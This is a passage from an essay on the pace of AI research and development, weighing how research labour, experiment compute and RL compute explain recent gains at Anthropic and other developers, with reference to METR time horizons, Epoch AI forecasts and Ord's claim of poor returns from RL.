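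In the version of the model that includes researchers, Whitfill and colleagues give labour a weight of about two-thirds in research and experiments a weight of one-third. With those weights, 1% more labour eventually makes training about 0.64% more efficient. If growth in research compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep horizons growing at the same speed.

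If compute for experiments stopped growing, efficiency could keep improving at a steady rate only if each doubling of efficiency made researchers about three times as productive. A larger productivity gain would speed up progress in efficiency, and a smaller one would gradually slow it.

Anthropic's experience gives the optimistic side some support. If AI gave the company's researchers little help a year or so ago and now makes them 12 times as productive, research labour has recently grown faster than 6.7-fold a year. But employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and one year of such growth is not enough. Growing 6.7-fold a year for three years would mean a 300-fold increase. AIs that do research also run on chips, so a chip shortage would limit how many of them a company could use.

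The formula may also overstate how easily labour can replace experiments. It assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments, but some questions can be answered only by training a large model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important advances in pre-training showed little benefit at small scale. An AI researcher with excellent taste could avoid many useless experiments but might still have to wait for the few necessary ones to run.

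Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the growth of research compute has already contributed more than METR's estimate suggests. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, since their extra ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

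labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Under this formula, tripling the pace requires about 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only three times as much of each if they grow together. If they did grow together, labour supplied 55% of their combined contribution on a logarithmic scale. If that combined contribution equals the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI accounts for less than half.

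This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use a separate part of the budget, but it weakens the case that progress could continue without more chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so its recent acceleration happened while its researchers were getting many more chips. METR's analysis of bottlenecks might settle more of the question, but Anthropic redacted it, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

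AI has sped up research more than most forecasters expected, which suggests that a lack of experiments was holding research back less than they had thought. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But no leading developer has yet had to make progress with a nearly constant supply of research compute. Better researchers could probably offset a moderate slowdown in compute growth for a year or two. It is much less certain that they could do so for the five years or more that a thousandfold increase in RL compute may take.

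### The 2025 predictions and the 2026 record

Epoch AI correctly predicted in 2025 that RL compute would stop growing tenfold every few months. Some forecasters expected this to slow progress. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The essay predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

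That slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. RL reached a sizeable share of training compute at some companies in 2025, yet Anthropic's score on its capabilities index then began to rise almost twice as fast. METR found a smaller acceleration when it included models from all developers, with growth 1.4 times as fast as before. The difference means either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

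The evidence from public models alone is less clear. Mowshowitz acknowledges that their scores could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with little other change in the rate of progress. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers whether an unusually large increase in training compute caused the jump in the spring. If it did, progress could return to its earlier pace when compute growth does. But Todd also finds that growth in frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini revenue, accelerated from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Customers' spending is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, although it also depends on marketing and how quickly companies adopt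 a product.

The prediction could still come true in 2027. The index and METR's horizons both rely largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are the tasks RL suits best. Both measures could keep rising while progress on less well-defined work slows. *AI 2027* made forecasts for a wider range of measures, and by July progress on the quantitative ones was about 75% of the predicted pace, up from 65% in February.

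### Why continued progress does not refute Ord

Ord's claim is about how much a model improves when only RL compute grows. But in 2026, OpenAI also returned to larger pre-training runs, developers built better training tasks, and AI took over more of the research. If these changes contributed enough, overall progress could have sped up even with poor returns from RL.

Suppose that a developer increases both pre-training and RL compute tenfold and makes its training three times as efficient. At Ord's rate, tenfold growth in RL has the same effect as 2.15 times more pre-training. The combined gain equals

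10 × 2.15 × 3 ≈ 65 times more pre-training compute.

If RL were as effective as pre-training, the combined gain would be 10 × 10 × 3 = 300. An outsider who observed a 300-fold gain could not tell from that figure alone whether Ord was wrong or efficiency had improved 14-fold instead of threefold, since 10 × 2.15 × 14 is also about 300 at Ord's rate. Both explanations are plausible because Epoch AI's range for yearly efficiency gains runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

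Judging by the record, developers still seem able to turn compute into intelligence, whether through pre-training, experiments or RL. This does count against Ord's broader suggestion that they may be losing that ability.
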